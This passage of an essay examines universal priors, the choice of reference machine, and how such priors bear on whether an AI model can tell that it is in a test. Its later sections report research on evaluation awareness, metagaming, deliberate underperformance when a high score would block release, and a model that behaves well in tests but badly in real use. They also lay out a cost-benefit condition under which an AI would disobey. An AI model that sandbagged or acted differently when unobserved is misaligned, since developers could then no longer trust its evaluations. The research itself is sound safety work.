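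Somebody chose the built-in instructions of $U$, just as somebody chose those of $V$, although $V$ may look rigged because its designers included exactly the routine that helps one side. Neth (2022) makes this point in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* with a string that has contained only zeros so far. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, so someone who uses that machine may expect a one next.

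The name comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, but predicting that the next one will be grue means predicting that it will be blue. "Green" seems simpler only because English has a word for it and needs a clause to define "grue". A language that began with "grue" would need a clause to define "green".

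### Universal priors made to order

Requiring that shorter descriptions get more weight rules out little. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, *any* probability distribution corresponds to a preference for short descriptions in some code. The code gives each possibility of probability $P$ a codeword of $-\log_2 P$ bits, rounded up to a whole number. These lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality, so a self-delimiting code with these lengths exists.

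A choice of code can reproduce the distributions that come from the principle of indifference. Suppose someone lists depth 0, depth 1, depth 2 and depth 3 or more, and gives each a probability of 1/4. The codewords 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce the same probabilities. Someone who gives 1/2 to the base level and divides the rest among simulations could use 0 for the base level and 10, 110 and 111 for the others. The two people now disagree about which code to use instead of which partition, and each can claim to favour short descriptions.

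These codes cover only four cells, whereas a universal prior has to leave some weight for every computable hypothesis. That is a weak restriction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the fact that we can mix a universal prior $M$ with any computable distribution $\rho$:

$$M' = 0.001\,M + 0.999\,\rho$$

The mixture $M'$ is still universal, because every hypothesis keeps at least a thousandth of its former weight. But no string's probability under $M'$ differs from its probability under $\rho$ by more than 0.001. A human life produces a finite record, so we can choose almost any probabilities for all the records a life might produce, and some universal prior will nearly match them. The usual guarantee about prediction also holds. Since $M'$ gives each string at least a thousandth of the probability that $M$ does, its total loss is at most about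 10 bits more than $M$'s.

Sterkenburg describes a theorem showing that choosing weights in this way is equivalent to choosing a machine. Leike and Hutter use it to show how a bad choice can affect AIXI, an agent that Hutter defined as an ideal of intelligent behaviour. AIXI has a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

In one of their examples, the machine reads $m$ random bits before each program. If the $k$-th bit is 1, the machine reverses the agent's $k$-th action, so that "left" becomes "right". For the first $m$ steps, the agent therefore expects the same results whatever it does, so an agent that lives for only $m$ steps has no reason to prefer any action to another.

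Their *dogmatic prior* is worse. We pick any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "always do nothing", and add a hypothesis that the world behaves as the original universal prior predicts while the agent obeys the rule, but gives it no further reward once it disobeys. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With suitable weights, the agent is 99% sure of this hypothesis and will obey as long as it expects the rule to earn an average reward above 0.01. For example, it could obey a rule that predicts only every third bit correctly, even though random guessing would do better.

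The agent never discovers its mistake. While it obeys, the threatening world and the ordinary ones predict the same observations, so their odds stay where the prior put them. The odds for the person at the desk are stuck for the same reason. The agent can also lose a great deal because of a hypothesis that makes no difference to what it observes.

### What converges with more data

Neth describes the usual answer to worries about gruesome machines, which is that different universal priors converge as data accumulate, so the choice of machine matters only at the beginning. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, similarly hold that the choice of nonzero priors makes no difference to predictions in the long run, though it can matter a lot in the short run. They suggest reducing the problem by putting what we already know in front of the new data, so that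 the combined string is never short.

The predictions of two universal priors converge with probability 1 if a computable process generates the data, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two such priors there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge. And a given number of zeros may not be enough to make someone with a gruesome machine expect another zero.

For the simulation question, more data doesn't reduce the effect of the choice of language. Suppose one person uses $U$, another uses $V$, and both have experienced a lifetime of ordinary mornings. They may agree almost exactly about the chance of rain tomorrow. But the base-level world and the matching simulation gave each of those mornings the same probability, so the first person's odds are still a million to one for the base level and the second person's are still $2^{100}$ to 1 for the simulation. Putting earlier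 experience in front of the data doesn't help either, because both hypotheses also give that experience the same probability.

Convergence could help with simulations whose operators intervene. If they changed something every Tuesday, people with different machines would eventually agree about Tuesdays.

### Looking for a natural machine

The obvious remedy is to exclude strange machines. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter calls formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest. As a more modest approach, he suggests listing properties that a natural machine should have and showing that at least one machine has them all.

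In 2010, Markus Müller, who later proposed algorithmic idealism, tried to find natural machines. His method is like a random walk in which each step goes from one machine to another that it can imitate, and steps that need shorter translators are more probable. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often would be those that others can imitate with short translators, and we could call them natural. Leike and Hutter report that no such stable pattern exists.

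They also consider accepting a machine only if short translators connect it in both directions to a standard one, but someone then has to choose the standard machine. The rule would also accept some bad machines. By their count, a machine with the dogmatic prior needs only about 7 bits to imitate an ordinary machine when the threat has 99% of the weight. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the translator needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine and the rule of behaviour, which can be as short as "always do nothing".

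One could instead choose the simplest universal machine, for instance the one with the fewest internal states. But which machine is simplest depends on how machines are described. Counting states favours machines with few states and many symbols, while counting symbols favours the opposite.

Another option is a machine that is easy to build under our physics, which Ebtekar and colleagues mention as one way for people to agree on a common reference. This is a sensible choice for predicting what happens in our world, but it assumes too much when the question is whether our world is simulated. If we are simulated, the physics that makes some computations easy for us belongs to the simulation, and we don't know which computations are easy outside it. A language based on our physics would probably give our own laws a short description and different laws a long one. It would then assign a lower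 prior probability to simulators whose physics is unlike ours, although we have no evidence about them.

Defenders can still say that description length handles redescription better than indifference does. By Hutter's result on regrouping, the weights for edge lengths and face areas in the cube factory agree up to a constant factor, because a short program can square a number. But the factory's conflicting answers of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 differ by only one or two bits, so a constant factor of that size would allow all three.

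### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for a neutral language. They accept that "simplicity" can stand for any preference, and propose to measure how *accessible* something is to a particular reasoner by the length of the shortest pointer to it, given everything the reasoner already has. For a person with no other resources, the shortest pointer to *Hamlet* might be its full text. Someone with a decompression program could use a compressed file, someone with an internet connection could use a short download command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

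They call everything the reasoner has an *information vantage point*. Formally, it is a universal machine $U$ that can look things up in a long string $q$, which might contain a copy of the whole World Wide Web. Let $M^q$ be the universal prior for this machine, let $\mu_p$ be a rival predictor with code $p$, and let $L$ be the total loss on the data $x$. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, up to an additive constant,

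$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \leq I^q(p : x)$$

The right-hand side is the number of bits by which $p$ would shorten the description of $x$ for someone who already has $q$. A rival can therefore do much better than $M^q$ only if its code already contains information about the data that $q$ lacks, such as next year's sports results. There is also a proof that no short procedure, even one that uses random numbers, can be expected to produce such code. A person at this vantage point may predict badly but has no realistic way to find a much better method.

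This is the best answer so far to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary, at least for prediction. If the reasoner has other languages available, $q$ contains translators for them, and using one requires only a pointer, so the choice of $U$ matters much less.

For the question of simulation, however, the choice of pointer lengths brings back the partition problem. Suppose $q$ contains translators for both $V$ and $W$, each with a two-bit pointer. The shortest base-level program now uses the translator for $W$, and the shortest simulation program uses the one for $V$. Both take 903 bits, so the odds are almost exactly even. If the pointer to $V$ took 12 bits instead, the odds would be about a thousand to one for the base level. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one set of pointers, because it limits only losses in prediction, and the two hypotheses predict equally well.

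The vantage point also varies from person to person. A programmer with a large library for reading computer memory would have a shorter program for a simulated observer than someone without the library. If we treated the resulting weights as probabilities that hypotheses are true, installing the library could make it more likely that the programmer is simulated. Ebtekar and colleagues defend $M^q$ as a method of prediction and don't claim that accessible hypotheses are more often true.

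The probabilities also depend on what counts as data and what counts as background. If a long run of zeros counts as data, the probability that the next symbol is a one falls towards zero as the run gets longer. If the same run is part of $q$ and prediction starts afresh, that probability never falls below a certain positive level, because the method must now compete with predictors that need to be accurate only from this point on. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the two approaches serve different goals, low loss over a whole lifetime and low loss in each new episode. Someone who wants to know how probable it is that they are simulated has neither goal.

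### Occam's razor and Neth's dilemma

Many supporters of the universal prior regard it as a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg objects that the proofs of good prediction never use the preference for short programs. He also argues that calling a hypothesis simple always presupposes some way of measuring length, just as calling it probable presupposes some distribution. The invariance theorem doesn't provide a measure that everyone must share, because we can choose two universal priors whose probabilities for a particular string differ by as large a factor as we like.

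He also doubts that the universal prior is a useful ideal to approximate. For any computable prediction method, we could design a universal machine on which that method counts as an approximation. The advice to approximate the universal prior therefore rules out no computable method until someone specifies a machine. He thinks reasons for preferring one machine are reasons for particular assumptions about the world, and that people would do better to defend those assumptions openly.

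Neth's objection is that two standard defences of universal priors conflict. When critics say that the prior depends on the machine, supporters reply that different universal priors converge. When critics say that nobody can compute the prior, as Putnam's argument shows, supporters reply that we can use computable approximations. But different computable approximations don't always converge. The convergence theorem requires, roughly, that neither prior gives zero probability to something to which the other gives positive probability. Exact universal priors give every computable hypothesis positive probability, but two approximations may exclude different hypotheses. Supporters must therefore choose between a prior that nobody can use and usable approximations that may never converge.

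For hypotheses with the same predictions, the first defence fails even if the priors are exact. Someone who could calculate the universal prior perfectly on both $U$ and $V$ would still get two incompatible answers about whether they are simulated.

### How a machine resembles a partition

Choosing a machine is very similar to choosing a partition. The universal prior gives equal probability to all strings of code of the same length, and the machine determines which hypothesis each string belongs to. Half of all strings begin with 0, and on $V$ these use the routine for reading computers. $U$ divides the same strings differently. Someone using $U$ and someone using $V$ can each say they have treated all strings alike, just as one person can treat all edge lengths alike and another all face areas.

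Applying the principle of indifference to every partition produces contradictory probabilities. Choosing one universal machine and keeping to it avoids this contradiction, but two people who choose different machines can still disagree about the odds between two computable hypotheses. The lengths of the programs that translate between the machines limit this disagreement to a finite factor.

Coherence doesn't make the answer unique. The person who uses $U$ and the person who uses $V$ can check each other's calculations and find no mistake. To persuade the other to switch, either would need a reason to think that their own machine's short programs are more often true than the other machine's, and neither the axioms of probability nor the invariance theorem supplies one.

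## Whether these priors can tell an AI system that its environment is simulated

Every day, developers train language models on invented exercises and test them in invented situations, such as a factory where the model has to record a safety reading that is over the limit. There are therefore known cases of AI systems in artificial environments, which developers can count, but no known cases of simulated people.

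"Simulated" has a narrower meaning here than it did for the person at the desk. A model in a test runs in the same world, and on the same sort of computer, as a model helping a customer. Only the situation it reads about is made up. The hypothesis that a model's environment is simulated is self-locating, because it concerns which of its many *episodes* (runs from first message to last) the model is in. It is also easier to test than the simulation hypothesis, because made-up situations often contain signs of invention.

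### Counting tests and conversations

Suppose a developer runs a model through 100,000 test episodes and 10 million real conversations, so about 1% of its episodes are tests. If we count episodes equally, as Bostrom counts observers, a model that knows only these totals should be about 1% confident that it is in a test.

Suppose the model finds evidence of fraud in a company's accounts, and that this happens in 1,000 of the tests but only 10 of the real conversations. Of these 1,010 episodes, 99% are tests. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The prior odds of a test are 1 to 100. The scenario occurs in 1 of every 100 tests and 1 of every million real conversations, so the likelihood ratio is 10,000 to 1 and the posterior odds are 100 to 1.

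The principle of indifference, applied to "test" and "real", gives a 50% probability of "test" both for an episode in general and for one with the fraud scenario. But someone who starts at 50% and then treats the scenario as evidence ends at odds of 10,000 to 1, or 99.99%. So the principle contradicts itself even with the same two cells, depending on whether we apply it before or after reading the scenario. A defender could reply that the totals are evidence favouring one cell, so the principle doesn't apply to anyone who knows them. It would still apply to a model that doesn't know them, and developers don't usually tell a model how many tests they have run.

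The artificial share depends on what we count. If the developer also ran 40 million training episodes and we count those as artificial, the share rises from 1% to 80%. If we leave them out but count messages instead of conversations, it rises to about 9%, assuming a typical test has 50 messages and a typical conversation has five. The same choices arose in counting observers, but here we can settle some of them by considering why the question is being asked. Someone who wants to know whether a harmful reply would reach a real person should count training episodes as artificial, because a reply in training wouldn't reach anyone either.

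### What description length adds

A program that prints what the model reads has to produce our world, find the computers running the model and pick out one episode. Nearly all of the program is the same whether the episode is a test or a real conversation. The two versions differ in the last part of the code that locates the episode, which might name a class ("a test of this model" or "a use of this model") and then give an index within it.

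Suppose naming the first class takes 12 bits and naming the second takes 10. The index cancels the effect of the number of episodes in each class, so the prior odds of a test are 1 to 4. The fraud scenario then raises the odds to 2,500 to 1. If every episode had an address of the same length, each class's weight would be proportional to its number of episodes.

| How we assign the prior | An episode in general | An episode with the fraud scenario |
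|---|---|---|
| Indifference, applied afresh each time | 50% | 50% |
| Indifference, then Bayes' rule | 50% | 99.99% |
| Equal weight for each episode | 1% | 99% |
| Class and index, "use" shorter by 2 bits | 20% | 99.96% |
| Class and index, "test" shorter by 2 bits | 80% | 99.998% |

The two names should be of similar length because they describe similar things. A gap of two bits is much smaller than the gaps of 20 or 62 bits in the arguments about simulated worlds, and the invariance theorem easily allows two machines to differ by that much. The last row shows the result on a machine where "test" has the shorter name. Switching to that machine changes the answer a lot for an episode in general, but hardly at all for the fraud scenario, where the evidence is strong.

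Data can also correct a bad choice of machine in this case, because the developer knows which past episodes were tests. If we gave a universal predictor the labels of enough randomly drawn episodes, it would come to assign a probability of about 1% to the next one being a test, and an initial disadvantage of two bits would add only about two bits to its total loss. We can't make the same correction for worlds, because nobody has labels for which ones are simulated. So a description-length prior adds little where we can count episodes, and where we can't, the probability it assigns depends on an arbitrary choice of language.

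### Whether language models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. They usually measure it by showing the model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test.

The first large study of this kind was *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study used nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. It measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.83 overall, and results went up to 0.95 on transcripts in which a model carried out a task with tools. People did better overall, reaching 0.92 in the study's simple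 human comparison.

Li and colleagues built a newer collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They wrote 16 questions and took four more from Needham's study. One asks whether someone will use the output or merely grade it. For each model, they chose up to five questions that worked well on a sample, and scored each transcript by the fraction of those questions to which the model answered "test". Results for twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. At each of the three companies whose models aren't openly available, the newest model did best. This study had no human comparison and used different transcripts, so we can't tell from its results whether models have caught up with people.

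In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded the internal activity of six open models on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity as a direction for separating real conversations from the questions in an honesty test. At each model's best layer, this gave an AUROC above 0.7, but at some other layers it did worse than chance. Two of the models had published versions from each stage of training. The distinction was already present in both before they were trained to act as assistants, and it became clearer with that training.

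The models rarely put the distinction into words. Heidari and colleagues had another model check 3,000 responses from each of the six models for any sign that the responding model thought it was being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses had none. The internal measure was also a poor predictor of which responses would mention a test.

However, mentions of being evaluated can increase sharply during training. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, tested whether models would secretly break rules or deceive people. It compared an early and a late version of a model from one experimental training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning explicitly referred to being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

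OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, explains that this run was part of the training of its model o3. The increase occurred in tests of the model's behaviour. In tests of its engineering ability, the share that mentioned a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) stayed at zero. The paper instead uses the broader term *metagaming* for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. Models use words like "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, so it is hard to tell which of the two a model believes it is in.

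Developers' reports differ on how often models mention being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 report from the same company in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. By contrast, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model Beam mentioned tests about as often in most of its safety evaluations as in real use. The exception was a test of whether users can talk the model out of its safeguards. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

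### Cues and priors

A model could answer "test" because something in the transcript looks artificial, which affects the likelihoods, or because it expects tests to be common, which is a prior. The AUROC can measure only the effect of the likelihoods. If a model multiplied its odds of a test by a hundred for every transcript, the order of the transcripts and the AUROC would stay the same. Li and colleagues chose the measure partly for this reason, since asking a model about tests may make it more inclined to suspect one in any transcript.

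High scores therefore don't mean that a model would usually be right when it labels a real-world episode as a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. Among the 746 transcripts in the newer study, 83% of those it labelled as tests would be tests. Among the developer's 10.1 million episodes, it would label 80,000 tests correctly and two million real conversations incorrectly, so only about 4% of the episodes it labelled as tests would be tests. To correct this, the model would have to combine the cues with the 1% prior.

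In one experiment, Li and colleagues asked six models directly whether real coding sessions, in which one of the six had been the assistant, were tests. About half of the answers were "test", which looks more like indifference between two cells than an estimate of how common tests are. But the questions may have suggested the answer, and a model might reasonably assume that people who ask such questions have included plenty of tests.

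The same experiment shows how strongly models respond to style. Every model rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and the assistant's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, though it should have had no effect because all the sessions were real.

This matters for the most realistic kind of test, in which a developer takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has a new model write another. The earlier replies may still be in another model's style, so the likelihood ratio may not be 1, as it was at the desk, even though the user's words are exactly what a real user wrote. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages, the effect of the original assistant remained. The number of replays would determine the probability of being in one only if the replays contained no such traces. With 10,000 perfect replays and 10 million conversations,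 that probability would be 0.1%.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. On two sets of tests, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the exchange, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked where the exchange came from. The questions aren't quite equivalent, since a test may use a practical task. Even so, if the model had a settled probability that it was reading a test, its answers should not differ this much.

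The rise from 2.0% to 20.6% is harder to interpret. Both versions of the model took the same tests, so a change in the cues can't explain it. The later version may have been better at noticing those cues, more inclined to write about them, or quicker to expect a test. It would be surprising if the model had come to expect tests more in general, because mentions in the engineering tests stayed at zero. OpenAI also found little metagaming in real use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. But these percentages measure how often a topic appears in written reasoning, and a model that mentions tests in 1% of its episodes doesn't necessarily assign each episode a 1% probability of being a test.

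Researchers could look for a prior directly by telling the model how common tests are and checking whether its answers shift as Bayes' rule requires. Neither Li and colleagues nor Heidari and colleagues tried this. The evidence so far shows that models respond to cues, but not whether they have anything like a stable prior.

### Whether trained networks approximate the universal prior

Some researchers think that training makes language models approximate Solomonoff's prior. If so, the arguments about description length might predict how a model would estimate its chance of being simulated.

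Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, try to prove the claim. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so it can serve as a code in which probable texts are short. For any text, the model, the coded text and a few decoding instructions together form a program that outputs the text. Training reduces the model's loss, which shortens the coded text and so gives the program more weight. Wan and Mei add up the weights of such programs. The total can't exceed the universal prior, which includes every program, but it gets closer as the loss falls.

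Wan and Mei don't show how close it gets, and the program also has to include the model. A model with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 160 billion bits, a million times Hutter's estimate for the known laws of physics. Wan and Mei avoid counting these bits by building the trained model into the reference machine. This is legitimate because the machine remains universal, but someone could do the same with any computable predictor, however bad. So the proof gives no reason to think that the model's preferences match those of a universal prior on a machine chosen in advance.

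Experiments provide better evidence. Sterkenburg discusses a study in which Mingard and colleagues (2025) gave small networks random parameters and checked which functions they computed. Functions with short descriptions, as measured by a common compression method, came up much more often than complicated ones. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that disproportionately many of a wide network's parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could compute. They also cite Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained networks on the output of random programs to make them imitate Solomonoff's method.

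Ebtekar and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A narrow network isn't the same as a short program, and it isn't yet known whether the bias extends to short programs of every kind. Good results after training on random programs don't settle this, because many rules fit any finite set of examples and disagree about new ones, so some of the success must come from biases the network had before training.

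Sterkenburg accepts that Mingard's finding may be important but doesn't think that describing it as an approximation to the universal prior helps. The networks favour functions that have short descriptions under one type of compression. Every computable predictor favours something, and it is more useful to ask on which data that preference works and on which it fails. He also argues that the advice to get closer to the universal prior amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

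Even if networks approximate the universal prior closely, that would tell us little about the odds they assign to being in a simulation. Training changes a network only by rewarding better predictions or more successful actions. A base-level world and a perfect simulation of it produce the same text and the same rewards, so training does not systematically shift the network's odds between them.

Tests often continue differently from real conversations, so a network that recognises them can predict the rest of the text better. Training therefore favours learning to tell the two apart and learning how common tests are in the training data. That frequency may differ greatly from the frequency of tests among the network's own later episodes.

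### Bostrom's suggestion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that an AI system might behave better if it thinks it may be simulated. A system that could take over the world may cooperate instead if it thinks it may be in a simulation whose operators will reward it for cooperating and punish it for rebelling. It may do this even if it is at the base level and no such operators exist. Elga's Dr Evil gives up his plans for a similar reason.

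Whether this works depends on both the probability and the stakes. Suppose an AI system would gain $G$ by disobeying if its situation is real, and lose $L$ if it is simulated. If $p$ is its probability of being simulated, it does better to obey when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{G}{L}$$

Suppose the gain is ten times the loss, so that the AI system obeys only if the odds of a simulation are better than 10 to 1. If the only simulations are the developer's tests, a system that counts episodes would disobey in an ordinary conversation, where the odds are 1 to 100, and obey in the fraud scenario, where they are 100 to 1. A system that applied indifference afresh each time would disobey in both. A system that used a class and an index would act like the one that counts episodes, on either machine.

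Bostrom's suggestion also covers simulators outside our world, where there is nothing to count. A system that followed his rule for observers would first have to estimate how many simulated systems like itself there are. With a description-length prior, the odds depend on the choice of machine. On $U$, which favoured the base level by about a million to one, the threatened loss would have to be about a million times the gain. On $V$, which favoured the simulation by $2^{100}$ to 1, almost any threat would be enough. If the system instead agrees with Müller that there is no fact about which copy it is, it can still take the risk of an intervention into account, but it has to estimate how likely one is.

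The system also needs to know what the simulators want. If it thinks they are equally likely to reward or punish disobedience, and by the same amount, the expected rewards and punishments cancel out whatever the value of $p$. If it expects them to have aims of their own, it may try to please them instead of its developers, as in the argument that the universal prior is malign. Bostrom's suggestion therefore requires a second prior, over simulators' preferences, which raises the same problems as the first.

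Existing models sometimes behave as Bostrom's suggestion predicts, at least in tests. Apollo Research reports that reasoning about being evaluated makes o3 less likely to act covertly. But the effect isn't reliable. OpenAI describes a test of whether a model will deliberately do badly after learning that a high score would prevent its release. Between the end of the experimental run and the release of o3, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Li and colleagues also mention that a model may behave badly in a test because it thinks its actions there have no consequences.

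Even where suspecting a test improves a model's behaviour, its behaviour in real cases depends on whether the suspicion comes from counts or from cues. A model that relied only on the counts would treat all 1,010 episodes with the fraud scenario alike, so it would also behave well in the ten real ones. A model that could identify those ten by their cues might behave well in all 1,000 tests and badly in every real case, and the test results would not reveal the problem to its developers.
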